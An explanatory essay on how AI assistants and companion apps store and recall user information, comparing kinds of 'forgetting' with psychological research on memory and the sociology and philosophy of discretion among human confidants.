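# Memory, forgetting and discretion in AI companions and assistants

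## What do AI assistants and companions remember, and what can forgetting mean for them?

Persistent memory is information about a user that an AI assistant or companion carries from one conversation into later ones. The general-purpose assistants ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google) have some form of it, and so does Replika, an app in which a user talks to one artificial companion over months or years. Mostly it saves users from repeating themselves. Someone who has told an assistant that she is vegetarian doesn't have to say so again the next time she wants a recipe. But people also tell these systems about illnesses, debts and marriages, sometimes including things they have told nobody else, and the same memory can store these too.

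That puts the software in something like the position of a confidant, someone trusted with private things in the expectation of discretion. Discretion here means judgement about when to raise, use or pass over what one knows about another person. Human confidants exercise it with memories that fade and blur involuntarily, while an assistant works from stored text, which stays the same until a person or program changes it.

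### How a model with no memory remembers

A language model, the program that writes an assistant's replies, keeps nothing by itself from one conversation to the next. Writing a reply doesn't change the model. Even within a single chat, the software around the model provides the continuity. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for developers, describes each request for text as "independent and stateless," so a developer who wants the model to follow a knock-knock joke has to send the earlier lines along with the newest one. Anthropic tells developers that Claude works the same way by default. By the tenth message of a chat, the model is processing the first nine again, together with its own replies.

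Persistent memory stretches this arrangement across conversations. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, a set of tests for the ways in which models misuse stored information about users, write the scheme down in a few symbols. A user's memory is a set of short statements,

*M* = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ},

for instance "The user is vegetarian" and "The user teaches kindergarten". When the user opens a new conversation with a question *q*, the software builds the input

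*p* = [*M* ∥ *q*],

where the bars mean only that one piece of text follows the other. The model *f* then produces an answer *y* from the whole of *p*, which in the notation of probability is *y* ~ *f*(· | *p*): the answer is one draw from the replies that the model makes more or less likely, given that input. Nothing inside the model has changed. The "remembering" consists of some notes turning up above the question.

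Developers choose how much of *M* to include. In the simplest version, the software pastes in the entire set every time, and Pulipaka and colleagues believe many products do this. Part of their evidence comes from people who coaxed the hidden instructions out of those products, so their account is partly inferred from outside and may be out of date. OpenAI's help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, now describes a more selective approach, in which ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response and does not search the user's history for every response. It can draw on past chats, separately stored notes, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and, for some users, connected apps such as Gmail.

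Retention and recall, which ordinary talk about memory treats as one thing, can be separate in these systems. Retention is keeping information in a store, whether or not anything uses it. Recall is bringing a stored item into *p*, the material the model works from when it answers. If the software pastes in all of *M* every time, everything retained is also recalled, and any restraint has to come from the model as it composes its answer. In a selective system, an item can stay in the store for a year and never reach the model.

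An assistant that recalls an item may mention it, either by stating it or by plainly referring to it. It may also use the item silently, letting it shape the answer without any mention. Most silent use is harmless. For example, an assistant that remembers a user is vegetarian can suggest vegetarian recipes without explaining why. Silent use goes wrong when the item has no bearing on the question. Pulipaka and colleagues sort memories and questions into domains, such as health, work or intimate relationships, and use the term cross-domain leakage when a memory from one domain influences an answer in another to which it is irrelevant. A food allergy that shapes travel advice also crosses domains, but it is not leakage, because the allergy is relevant to the trip.

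### ChatGPT's memory, 2024 to 2026

ChatGPT's memory has gone through three stages, which differ in who decides what to record. In the first, which OpenAI began testing in February 2024 and launched that April, ChatGPT stored separate notes about the user, called saved memories, either on request or without being asked. In one example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a parent mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and when the parent later wants a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. From September 2024, ChatGPT also notified users when it had updated a memory, and they could open the list of memories from that notice and delete entries.

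OpenAI later criticized this version in *Dreaming*, its 2026 account of the whole development, comparing it to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. The version relied on strong cues, such as an explicit request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. The notes also went out of date. If a user had once asked for dinner "tonight" in Singapore, ChatGPT might still recommend Singaporean takeaways long after they had flown home.

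In April 2025 OpenAI let ChatGPT refer to the user's past conversations as well as to the list of saved notes. A background process that the company calls dreaming goes over many chats and writes up what seems useful, without the user asking. The result is synthesised memory, a profile that the system writes and rewrites from those chats. For a year ChatGPT used this profile alongside the saved notes, and OpenAI concedes that the profile was never good enough to be used alone. Paying users had it first. Free users got a lighter version in June 2025, which OpenAI described as giving short-term continuity.

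The third stage came in June 2026, when OpenAI rebuilt the system around dreaming. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that the rebuilt version went first to paying users in the United States, with free accounts to follow. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that users now see a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a list of single facts. The system also updates its memories as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

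By OpenAI's measurements, all this works much better than it did. The Decoder reports from the company's charts that success at retrieving facts about the user rose from 41.5 percent with the 2024 system to 67.9 percent in 2025 and 82.8 percent in 2026. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4 to 71.3 percent, and the score for staying current rose from 52.2 to 75.1 percent in the last year alone. OpenAI was testing its own product against its own idea of good memory, which is to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and stay current as time passes. Leaving out memories that don't belong in an answer is not a separate aim. It is covered, if at all, under preferences, which include instructions like "don't bring up Stan again". A system could presumably do very well on fact retrieval and still mention personal facts where it shouldn't.

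As ChatGPT's memory has improved, users have arguably become less able to see what it contains. The older list of notes is crude, but users can read all of it. OpenAI says the newer high-level summary may leave out details that are less relevant, unsuitable for a summary or drawn from sources that the product does not display individually. The "Sources" that can appear under an answer may also leave out factors that shaped it. Some users can still switch back to the older list. According to OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, ChatGPT keeps notes on that list until the user deletes them, while details drawn from past chats can change as the system updates what is helpful to remember.

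### Claude, Gemini and Replika

Anthropic has moved in nearly the opposite direction. Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's chats that the system refreshed every 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude now saves individual topics during a conversation, so a deadline mentioned in one chat is available in the next. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that the user can read, correct or delete. The files are easier to inspect than a rolling summary, but they have a drawback that users may not expect. Deleting a conversation used to remove its contents from the summary, whereas now the entries made from it remain until the user removes them separately.

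Gemini ties memory more closely to chats. It refers to past conversations and generates what Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* calls personalised insights, which may draw on sensitive information users have given it. Deleting a chat stops Gemini from using it for personalisation. The feature was on by default when Google launched it in Britain, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also announced a tool for importing memories and whole chat histories from rival assistants. Anthropic offers an experimental equivalent. Information disclosed to one company can therefore be transferred to another, and the copy that the first company still holds is a separate concern.

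Memory is a large part of what a companion app offers, and Replika describes its own in vaguer and warmer terms. Replika's *Profile Information* explains that users can read and remove individual memories in a Memory tab, while other memories belong to "a deeper system" that draws on patterns across the conversation history. Replika advises letting the system run automatically and deleting memories only when necessary, because deletion may affect what the companion can recall. It also says that the system keeps no permanent record of conversations, but doesn't explain how that fits with a deeper layer built on the overall conversation history.

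### One relapse, five kinds of forgetting

A request to "forget that" is ambiguous because it can refer to at least five operations. One case will show how much they differ.

At two in the morning, a woman tells her assistant that she drank that night after fourteen months sober. She is ashamed, and her sister doesn't know. The assistant answers sensibly, they talk for twenty minutes, and she goes to bed. Six weeks later she asks the same assistant to plan a dinner for eight friends.

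If the system has kept the disclosure and recalls it, it might open its answer by saying that it left out the wine because of her relapse. That is a mention, and it is a bad one if she is reading the menu aloud to a friend. The system might instead include elderflower and tonic without explanation. That is silent use, and she may be grateful for it or never notice. If she asks for help with a job application a week later, and the draft dwells on overcoming setbacks for no evident reason, the relapse has leaked into a domain where it doesn't belong, though she would have a hard time proving it.

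Now let her want the thing forgotten.

The cleanest way would have been never to store the relapse. Had she opened a temporary chat, which does not create or update persistent memory, the assistant could not have drawn on the relapse in its dinner answer. But if she came back the next morning still shaken, it would greet her as if the night had not happened. A transcript would still exist for a while. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, and Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives 30 days as the default for Claude's version. The system can also leave information out of memory itself, as Claude does by default with health. In these products, though, "not stored" usually means not stored in the memory feature. The ordinary conversation would stay in her history, and on a paid plan she could ask Claude to search for it and read it back to her.

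Decay is a rule by which stored items lose weight or expire with time or disuse. The plainest example on the market is Google's timer, which deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, though the user can change that to 3 months, 36 months or never. For the woman in the example, the relapse would stay available at full strength for a year and a half and then disappear from her account. Replika has something closer to a changing weight, but the weight increases: when the user affirms a correct recollection, that reinforces it. ChatGPT's rewriting is closer to updating a record than to letting it decay. Following the Singapore example, "The user has started drinking again" would become "The user relapsed in August 2026". That is more accurate and probably kinder, since it no longer describes her as drinking, but the dated entry will read the same in ten years if nothing removes it.

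With the third operation, not recalling, the relapse stays in the store but the software leaves it out of *p*. The assistant suggests a wine pairing with the dinner menu, and it seems to her to have forgotten. A selective system might well have retrieved the relapse if she had asked how to get through an evening when everyone else is drinking. Settings that sound stronger can work the same way. Pausing Claude's memory stops its use but keeps its contents. Turning off ChatGPT's memory leaves old chats in place, and OpenAI warns that turning it back on may create new memories from them. OpenAI also reserves a limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations, which the memory settings do not turn off.

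She might instead tell the assistant never to bring the relapse up. This asks for suppression, which means keeping an item in store while trying not to mention or use it. ChatGPT has a control for this, labelled "Don't mention this again". OpenAI says it reduces future references to the information but leaves the original source in place, so the relapse could still come up. An assistant that never mentioned the relapse could also keep using it, for example by leaving out the wine without saying why. OpenAI does not explain how it carries out the instruction, but if any system does so by adding a line to the model's input, that line has to name the forbidden subject, which puts the relapse in the model's input every time. Even so, suppression may be what she wants, since people often prefer a friend who knows and says nothing to one who doesn't know.

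Deletion means removing an item from every store that holds it or its derivatives. One conversation can leave a transcript, a saved note and a sentence in a profile, and deleting one of them may leave the others in place. Companies also keep some copies for a time where the user can't delete them. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, and Google keeps chats that human reviewers have examined for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. If the user's settings allowed the company to improve its models with her chats, what a model learned from them can't be deleted like a line of text. If the deletion does remove everything, she will have to explain her situation from the beginning the next time she writes, possibly late at night, when that is hardest.

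At the dinner party, all five can produce the same result, a menu with no mention of drinking. The differences appear later, in other situations. If her partner picks up her phone and asks the assistant what it knows about her, it may show a relapse that it merely failed to recall last month. Google says it will process user data to meet valid legal demands from government authorities. The response to such a demand depends on what data the company still holds, even if its assistant has avoided mentioning it. If she asks whether a new medicine is safe with alcohol, the system that deleted the relapse on her instructions will answer her as it would anyone else.

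She may well want the system to stay silent at dinner, remember well at two in the morning, and leave nothing for her partner to find. A promise to "forget" is ambiguous until someone specifies which operation it refers to. The question is therefore which of the five operations a user may expect, and when, including when she hasn't thought to ask.

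## How do people who are told secrets remember, forget and keep quiet?

Someone who confides in a friend doesn't say whether she expects him to forget what she told him or only to keep quiet about it. He will forget much of the conversation whether he wants to or not. He isn't supposed to repeat the story, and he will probably let her be the one to bring it up again. But confidants forget less of what matters than one might suppose, and they repeat more of it, so they are a weaker standard for AI memory than they may seem.

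### What fades

The oldest measurements of forgetting come from the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who around 1880 spent months memorising rows of nonsense syllables and relearning them after a delay. He measured what he called savings, the share of the original effort that he was spared the second time. If a row takes *L*₁ repetitions to learn and *L*₂ to relearn,

savings = (*L*₁ − *L*₂) / *L*₁.

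Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, repeated Ebbinghaus's experiment with Dros, then 22, as the only subject. He spent about 70 hours on it. Rows that had first taken him 31 repetitions to learn took 16 after twenty minutes, a saving of 47 percent. He saved 32 percent after a day, 17 after six days and 4 after 31 days. Ebbinghaus had saved 58 percent after twenty minutes, 34 after a day and 21 after a month. Dros's last figure may be too low, because he learned all the one-month lists near the start, when he was working faster. Correcting for that raises it to about 14 percent.

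These results come from two determined men learning nonsense syllables, which are unlike secrets, but the general shape of forgetting carries over, with a steep early loss that then levels off. A person who can't recite a row of syllables may still relearn it faster than a new one, which shows that some trace of it has remained. A simple recall test would miss that trace.

To measure memory for conversation, researchers record people talking, divide the transcript into "idea units" (the smallest pieces that carry information or feeling), and count how many the speakers can later recall. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), who reviewed this research for its bearing on legal testimony, report that people usually recall between 0 and 20 percent after delays of minutes to weeks. In one experiment they describe, 128 people tried to recall a seven-minute chat five minutes after it ended. They recalled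 10 percent on average, with individual scores ranging from 0 to 40 percent. Stafford, Burggraf and Sharkey (1987) also found that people recalled about 10 percent immediately after a conversation, and 4 percent a month later. After a month, participants were also less accurate and made more inferences, which suggests that they were filling gaps with what had probably been said.

A confidant is mostly a listener, and listeners tend to do worse than speakers. Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, had twenty groups of three young adults hold five-minute conversations in pairs while the third person sat within earshot playing computer chess. Everyone then watched a twenty-minute video about astrophysics and took a memory test that nobody had warned them about. People recalled 30 percent of what they had said themselves, 23 percent of what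 their partner had said to them, and 12 percent of what they had overheard. The earlier experiments that Brown-Schmidt and colleagues review mostly point the same way:

| Experiment | Delay | Own remarks recalled | Partner's remarks recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benoit and Benoit | 7 minutes | 15% | 17% |
| Brown-Schmidt and colleagues | at least 20 minutes | 30% | 23% |
| Ross and Sicoly | 3 to 4 days | 5.6% | 2.6% |
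| An earlier study by Brown-Schmidt's group | 1 week | 16.7% | 12.7% |

The topics and procedures differed, so these rows don't form a single curve. Speakers don't always remember more than listeners, since Stafford and her colleagues found the reverse. Still, the person who confesses something will often remember more of the conversation than the person who heard it.

Closeness doesn't seem to help people remember either. In Humphreys (2003), a thesis based on 144 pairs, participants recalled a larger share of a five-minute conversation with a stranger than of one with a close friend. Perhaps friends tell each other less that is new. The result may not apply to secrets, because a five-minute laboratory conversation is very different from a confession.

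### What stays

People mainly forget the wording of a conversation. *Who said what and when* (Hope and Gabbert, 2019) notes that people asked to recount everyday conversations tend to give the gist, often in a condensed or inferred form. A famous example is John Dean, Richard Nixon's White House counsel, who testified in 1973 that Nixon had said "a million dollars is no problem" when they discussed paying blackmailers. The psychologist Ulric Neisser compared the testimony with tapes that surfaced later. Nixon had said that one could get a million dollars, in cash, and that he knew where. Dean also had the date wrong by eight days, but Neisser concluded that he was right on the fundamental point.

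People also forget how something came to be said. Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur (1999), in *The Accuracy of Mothers' Memories of Conversations With Their Preschool Children*, asked mothers to interview their four-year-olds about a play session they had not seen, then tested the mothers' memory of the conversation about three days later. The mothers were poor at remembering who had said what, and whether the child had volunteered information or needed prompting. A confidant could similarly remember that a friend told him about her drinking but forget that he had kept asking until she did.

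People forget some things they are told more readily than others, which matters for secrets. They remember jokes and out-of-place remarks better than ordinary talk. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report an experiment by Pezdek and Prull in which people recognised sexually explicit remarks better than other remarks, especially when the setting made them incongruous, and the difference lasted at least five weeks. Emotion has a similar effect outside conversation. In *β-Adrenergic Activation and Memory for Emotional Events*, Cahill, Prins and colleagues (1994) showed people slides with either a dull story or a distressing one about a boy hit by a car, and tested them a week later. Those who had taken a placebo remembered the distressing part of the story particularly well. Propranolol, which blocks the action of stress hormones such as adrenaline, impaired memory of the distressing story but not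 of the dull one. This suggests that bodily arousal during an experience helps people remember it.

None of these experiments tested people who had just heard a friend's secret. But a secret told in tears at two in the morning is salient, unusual and upsetting to hear, all features that helped people remember in the experiments. If the woman in the earlier example, who drank after fourteen months sober, had phoned a friend instead of opening an app, he might have forgotten most of the twenty-minute conversation within a week, but he would probably never have forgotten that she relapsed.

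Details that people seem to have forgotten may still be in memory but hard to reach without a precise cue. Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin cite evidence that people can tell an exact transcript of their own earlier conversation from a paraphrase, including details they could not have produced unaided. In an assistant, this would be closer to a failure of recall than to deletion.

### What custom asks of a confidant

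The classic account of discretion is *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* (1906), by the sociologist Georg Simmel. He observes that all relationships require people to know some things about each other and not to know, or not to pursue, others. For Simmel, discretion includes both keeping the secrets one is told and staying away from whatever the other person hasn't chosen to show. He recognized that an attentive person picks up a great deal from slips and hesitations without prying, and can hardly be blamed for noticing, and he thought no simple formula could fix the boundary. He also thought that modern friendships tend to be partial. We might share our intellectual life with one friend and our religious feelings with another, and each is expected not to pry into the parts reserved for the rest.

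Erving Goffman, another sociologist, was more interested in what people do with knowledge they already have. In *On Face-Work* (1955), he describes how people protect one another's "face", the favourable image that a person claims in an encounter. One way is to avoid mentioning facts that would contradict that image. A guest who knows that the cheerful host lost his job on Tuesday doesn't bring it up. Such tact requires a good memory, since the guest has to remember which subjects to avoid.

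In *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel describes two people at a party, one of whom has recently published a hostile review of the other's book. Both know about the review, and each knows the other knows, but they talk about property prices and their travels. Nagel argues that this isn't dishonest, because anyone familiar with the convention understands what is going on. Because neither mentions the review, they don't have to deal with it together at the party. According to Metapsychology's review of his later book, *Concealment And Exposure*, Nagel wrote the essay in response to the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, when the American public was learning every detail of the president's sexual encounters. Nagel thought something had gone wrong with the conventions of privacy.

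Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory, set out in *Boundaries of Privacy* (2002), describes the confidant's position in the most detail. Under this theory, people regard private information as something they own, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner with duties. The two then settle rules, sometimes aloud but often tacitly, about who else may know, how much those others may learn, and how far the confidant may decide such things alone. Petronio uses the term "turbulence" for what happens when the rules break down, for instance because one of them thought "don't tell anyone" didn't cover spouses. These rules mostly concern passing information to other people. Two people could also agree, consistent with the theory, that one of them will destroy a letter, but friends seldom negotiate over what the other may remember.

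The listener, as well as the person who confided, may sometimes reopen a painful subject. Gail Jefferson analysed recorded conversations in *On "Trouble-Premonitory" Response to Inquiry* (1980) and showed that people with a trouble may hint at it when asked how they are. They say something like "pretty good", which is slightly weaker than "fine", and the other person can ask about it or let it pass. In *Little Words That Matter* (2006), Galina Bolden found that speakers often use "so" to introduce a topic from the other person's life, as in "So how did the interview go?", and that doing this shows attentiveness. Friends do raise each other's affairs, and may seem cold if they never do. Neither study dealt with secrets that had gone unmentioned for months. For those, a general "How have you been?" seems the safer opening, because the other person can still answer "fine".

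A confidant also has selfish reasons to keep quiet. *Secrets and Misperceptions*, a sociological study of how secrets spread, mentions the wish not to seem gossipy or untrustworthy. The moral reason is that talking about someone may wrong her even if she never finds out. The philosopher Cécile Fabre argues in *The Morality of Gossip* that some gossip fails to treat people with the concern and respect they are owed, whatever its social benefits.

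### How often confidants tell

The best figures on how often people actually reveal secrets come from Salerno and Slepian (2022), in *Morality, Punishment, and Revealing Other People’s Secrets*. They gave 152 people a list of twenty kinds of secret, ranging from theft and infidelity to planning a surprise, and asked which kinds someone they knew had confided to them. The participants reported 1,843 such secrets and admitted revealing 475 of them, or 26 percent. In a companion study that also counted secrets not confided directly, the figure was 30 percent.

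The rate of disclosure varied with the type of secret. Participants had revealed 13 percent of the habits and addictions confided to them that didn't involve drugs, 16 percent of abortions, 18 percent of mental health problems, 30 percent of cases of self-harm and 32 percent of cases in which someone had physically hurt another person. Some of these categories are small (the 13 percent is 8 secrets out of 60). Salerno and Slepian also point out that people may reveal a secret to get help for someone or to protect a third party. A participant who told a doctor about a friend's self-harm would be counted the same way as one who told all their coworkers.

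The totals are also incomplete, because participants answered once for each kind of secret, however many friends had confided one. Participants could report only what they remembered, so a secret that someone had completely forgotten counted as neither kept nor revealed. The study therefore can't show how much of the secrecy was due to forgetting.

Salerno and Slepian mainly studied motive, and found that people sometimes reveal a secret to punish its owner. Participants read about an imaginary friend who begs them not to tell anyone because a spouse might find out. About 34 percent said they would tell somebody if they considered the secret morally wrong, compared with 14 percent if they did not. For real confided secrets, moral outrage was associated with telling, but people were not more likely overall to reveal the more immoral secrets. Salerno and Slepian suggest that the seriousness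 of a secret may also make a confidant more protective. A human confidant's silence depends partly on what he thinks of the person who confided.

### Does discretion depend on forgetting?

One argument connects these facts about memory to the customs of silence, and concludes that the customs will not do for AI. It can be set out in four steps:

1. People forget most of what others confide in them.
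2. Custom could therefore confine itself to two acts, repeating a confidence to others and raising it with the person concerned. It left keeping unregulated, because nobody could keep very much.
3. A confidant that keeps everything, but never repeats or raises it, would satisfy the custom while defeating its purpose.
4. The custom therefore needs restating for AI systems, which can keep everything.

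People forget most of what they hear in conversation, but they may well remember the disclosures that worry us most. If forgetting were meant to ensure that nobody knew about the woman's relapse, human friends would fail her too. People with exceptional autobiographical memory are even less likely to forget. *A Case of Unusual Autobiographical Remembering* (Parker, Cahill and McGaugh, 2006) describes a woman who, given a date from decades of her life, could usually say what day of the week it had been and what she had done. As far as anyone knows, her friends did not need special rules of discretion for her. They could reasonably ask her, as they would anyone else, to keep quiet and use her judgement. But such people are very rare, so they can't show which customs would have developed if everyone had been like them. *False Memories in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory Individuals* (Patihis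 and colleagues, 2013) also found them as susceptible to false memories as other people.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that customs of discretion depend on forgetting. As a claim about discretion in general, it is nearly backwards, because a person can't be discreet about something he has forgotten. Nagel's two guests can be tactful about the review only because both remember it. Simmel, Goffman and Petronio don't derive their rules from the weakness of memory, and most of those rules would still make sense among people who never forgot. The absence of rules about retaining what one is told might depend on forgetting, but that is a narrower claim.

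Customs about secrets do sometimes cover keeping a record, as letters and diaries show. Correspondents have long asked each other to burn letters. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his diaries, manuscripts and letters unread, and people still argue about whether Brod was right to publish them instead. In a passage on written communication in his *Sociology* (1908), Simmel remarks that a letter is defenceless because anyone who holds it can show it around, and that people of finer feeling therefore regard indiscretion about letters as especially ignoble. These exceptions lend some support to the broader argument, because people made rules about keeping records where they could no longer rely on forgetting to protect them.

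If a friend writes about my troubles in her diary, she makes a lasting record of them, but most people would not feel betrayed. It would be wrong, though, for somebody else to read it. Wallace-Wolf (2020), in a philosophy dissertation on privacy, asks why reading another person's diary is wrong even when it contains only what she ate that day, and considers the idea that the reading itself is the violation. On that view, a lasting record is tolerable as long as nobody else reads it. By contrast, the philosopher Mark Tunick (2013) suggests in *Privacy and Punishment* that a person may have a legitimate interest in not having even a public fact put on lasting record and spread to more people than would otherwise learn of it.

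Whether a silent confidant with a perfect record defeats the purpose of the custom depends on what that purpose is. If it is to stop secrets from spreading, a system that truly never passed anything on would do far better than people who reveal a quarter of what they are told. If it is to spare someone embarrassment at dinner, silence is enough. The case against a perfect record is strongest if the purpose is to keep the person who confided in control of who will ever know, because a complete record can be copied, stolen or demanded long after the conversation, however discreet the confidant was at dinner. If, for illustration, a store of confidences had a 1 percent chance of being exposed each year, the chance over thirty years would be 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. A friend might also let something slip after thirty years, but he would remember much less by then.

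A friend probably wouldn't forget the relapse, so the argument doesn't support a demand that an assistant forget it. It still gives some reason to worry about three things that human confidants lose and software can keep.

The most obvious difference between a friend's memory and a transcript is detail. The friend remembers the relapse and perhaps the sound of her voice, while a transcript keeps every sentence in order, including what she said about her sister. A transcript is also harder to dispute. Dean's memory was right in substance, but people could dispute it until there were tapes, and they could dispute a friend's account of a phone call in the same way.

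An assistant may also be told more than any one friend is. Most of what people tell each other is minor and soon forgotten, and in Simmel's partial friendships no one friend hears all of it. Someone who consults an assistant about her work, her health and her marriage tells it things she would otherwise have divided among several people. A profile written from hundreds of such conversations could describe her more fully than any of her friends could, even though no single remark in it was much of a secret.

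The last is instant search. A person usually needs the right cue to recall an old detail, and the cue tends to come from the conversation, which gives slight assurance that the detail will be relevant. Someone looking for a detail in the friend's diary would have to read through it, but anyone with access to a transcript can type "sister" or "drinking" and find every instance in a second, for any reason.

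A custom of discretion for AI assistants would therefore have to cover what they store as well as what they repeat or bring up, and it would be stricter about transcripts than about bare facts. How much this matters depends on whether forgetting helped people or was only a limit they had learned to live with.

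## Is forgetting worth having, or only a human limit?

The philosopher Ali Boyle argues that engineers should build AI that forgets, because forgetting helps both thinking and social life. People usually treat forgetting as a failure, and Boyle describes being mortified when she introduced herself to a colleague and learned that they had already talked at length over a conference dinner. Even if forgetting helps people in the ways she claims, software might be able to get the same benefits without forgetting anything.

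### Does a perfect memory make thinking worse?

The best-known case against perfect memory is Jorge Luis Borges's story "Funes the Memorious", in which a young man falls from a horse and afterwards can't forget anything. He can reconstruct a whole day from memory, but doing so takes him a whole day. It annoys him that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the same dog seen from the front a minute later. The narrator suspects that Funes couldn't really think, since thinking means overlooking differences.

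The nearest real case to a person who never forgets may be S., a patient of the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria. According to *The Persistence and Transience of Memory* (Richards and Frankland, 2017), S. could forget something only by willing himself to, and he had trouble generalising across the instances he remembered so well. But we can't tell from one unusual man whether his memory caused the trouble.

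The psychologists Anderson and Schooler, in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (1991), give a less dramatic reason to think forgetting useful. Searching memory takes effort, so a good memory would put the items its owner is most likely to need within easiest reach. If *p* is the probability that she needs a certain memory now, *G* is what she gains by retrieving it and *C* is the cost of considering it, she should start with the most probable item, work down, and stop once

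*C* > *pG*.

To see how such probabilities behave, they took 730 days of *New York Times* headlines, a collection of speech to children and nearly five years of Anderson's email. They asked how likely a word or a correspondent was to turn up, given how long ago it had last done so. In all three sources the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), fell roughly as a power of the time *T* that had passed:

odds = *a* × *T*⁻ᵇ.

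For the email, *b* was 0.83. On the fitted curve, someone who wrote yesterday has about a 25 percent chance of writing today, and someone silent for a hundred days has less than a 1 percent chance. Each time the silence doubles, the odds fall by 44 percent, so most of the drop comes early, as in Ebbinghaus's forgetting curve, and the odds never reach zero. Anderson and Schooler think human memory follows this curve because events in the world do, though they concede that the match could be a coincidence.

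This theory is about which memories a person can reach easily. It gives no reason to destroy the others, and the long tail of the curve is some reason to keep them, since people occasionally write after a hundred days. An assistant has its own version of *C*, because every note in the model's input takes up room and may distort the answer. So the theory supports recalling memories selectively while keeping all of them stored.

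Richards and Frankland make a stronger claim, that losing information can itself improve decisions. They doubt that the brain forgets because it needs the room, since by one estimate a tenth of its neurons could store about a billion separate memories. They think forgetting helps because the world changes. In one experiment they describe, researchers taught flies that one of two odours came with an electric shock, then switched the odours. The researchers had slowed forgetting in some of the flies, and those flies were worse at learning the switch. In another, mice learned where to find a platform in a tank of water. A treatment that increased the growth of new brain cells made some of them forget the place, and those mice did better when the experimenters moved the platform to the opposite side. But when mice learned pairs of places and smells, the same treatment gave them no advantage with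 new pairs that didn't conflict with old ones.

Forgetting therefore helped the mice only where an old memory interfered with a new one. This can happen in a brain because the two memories share connections. An assistant can keep both notes, date them and favor the later one. Richards and Frankland point out that the supposed conflict between keeping old memories and learning new ones is weaker in artificial networks with an external memory. They still think discarding outdated information may be useful, however much room there is. That seems right for any system that can't reliably identify which of its notes are outdated.

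They also argue that forgetting prevents overfitting, where a statistical model fits its data so closely that it learns chance details and predicts new cases badly. Someone who remembers the pattern on every football she has seen is less prepared for the next one than someone who remembers only that footballs are made of pentagons and hexagons.

But a person can surely learn the pattern and still remember some of the footballs. *Memory instability as a gateway to generalization* describes a way of generalising in which the brain strengthens a feature that recurs across situations, rather than losing the details of each. On the design side, *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) separates the form in which a system stores an item from the form it uses to find it, so that each can suit its purpose.

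Blurring has risks too. Rats that receive shocks in one box gradually come to fear a different box as well, and Richards and Frankland report that blocking forgetting prevents this. They count the spread of fear as a benefit because danger may recur in new surroundings, but the rats had received no shocks in the other box. A synthesised profile could similarly reduce a user's single complaint about one doctor to "The user distrusts doctors", which would be less fair to the user than keeping the full conversation.

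People who dislike an assistant that never forgets may be objecting to its poor judgement rather than its memory. Chivavibul, in *To grow, we must forget… but now AI remembers everything*, imagines a friend called Mary with infallible recall, who keeps booking the same Italian restaurant and discourages sushi because her friend said last year that it wasn't her thing. Mary is tiresome because she assumes a year-old remark still determines what her friend wants tonight. A friend with the same memory and better judgement would suggest giving sushi another try.

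### Second chances

A person with a past may need other people's forgetfulness more than her own. Blanchette and Johnson, in *Data retention and the panoptic society* (2002), argue that institutions used to supply it by accident, because old paper files were so cumbersome to store and search. Computers made keeping the default. (There are exceptions: in the late 1990s Westchester County, New York, still had its first book of records, from 1684, but could no longer read its computer tapes from 1977.)

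Blanchette and Johnson argue that "social forgetfulness" is at risk and examine three areas where American policy has deliberately provided it. Bankruptcy law discharges debts, juvenile justice has let young offenders leave their records behind, and credit-reporting rules limit how long old failures count. They defend this as good for society as well as for the people it helps. They doubt that people who must hesitate over every act, knowing it will stay on record, make good democratic citizens. They also admit that people who never have to answer for anything don't learn responsibility.

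In all these examples, someone with power over a person's prospects, such as a lender or an employer, might hold her past against her. An assistant that talks only to her can't refuse her a mortgage. If it remembers that she went bankrupt, her public reputation doesn't suffer, and she may get better advice about her next loan. The argument for forgetting applies in full only if what the assistant remembers reaches someone else. A weaker form applies even if nothing leaks, because a person who knows that every remark will be kept may say less.

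The legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger wanted to make forgetting the default again. *Useful Void* (2007) called for a simple rule that would do this through both law and technology, and his book *Delete* (2009) proposed expiry dates for data. *Teaching Computers How to Forget*, on Schneier on Security, reproduces an account of the proposal in which each piece of data would carry a tag with its expiry date. The law would limit how long iTunes could keep a customer's purchase records, unless the customer wanted them kept longer. Cameras would set photographs to expire in a year or two, and people could choose a date 10,000 years away for the ones they cared about.

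Critics raised three objections. *Delete* opens with Stacy Snyder, a trainee teacher who lost her teaching qualification over a party photo she had put online. *When Folly Is Forever*, a review published by the American think tank EPPC, argues that her trouble came from blurring public and private life and had little to do with anyone remembering too well. Josh Keating, quoted in The Dish's *To Delete Or Not To Delete?* (2013), worries about accountability. Journalists can still find the racist remarks that a politician published in a newsletter in the 1980s, and he asks whether such remarks should disappear because they appeared on a blog. A computer scientist at TU Dresden thought engineered forgetting was hopeless on the internet, arguing that it would be stupid to forget first because anyone whose computer still remembered would gain an advantage.

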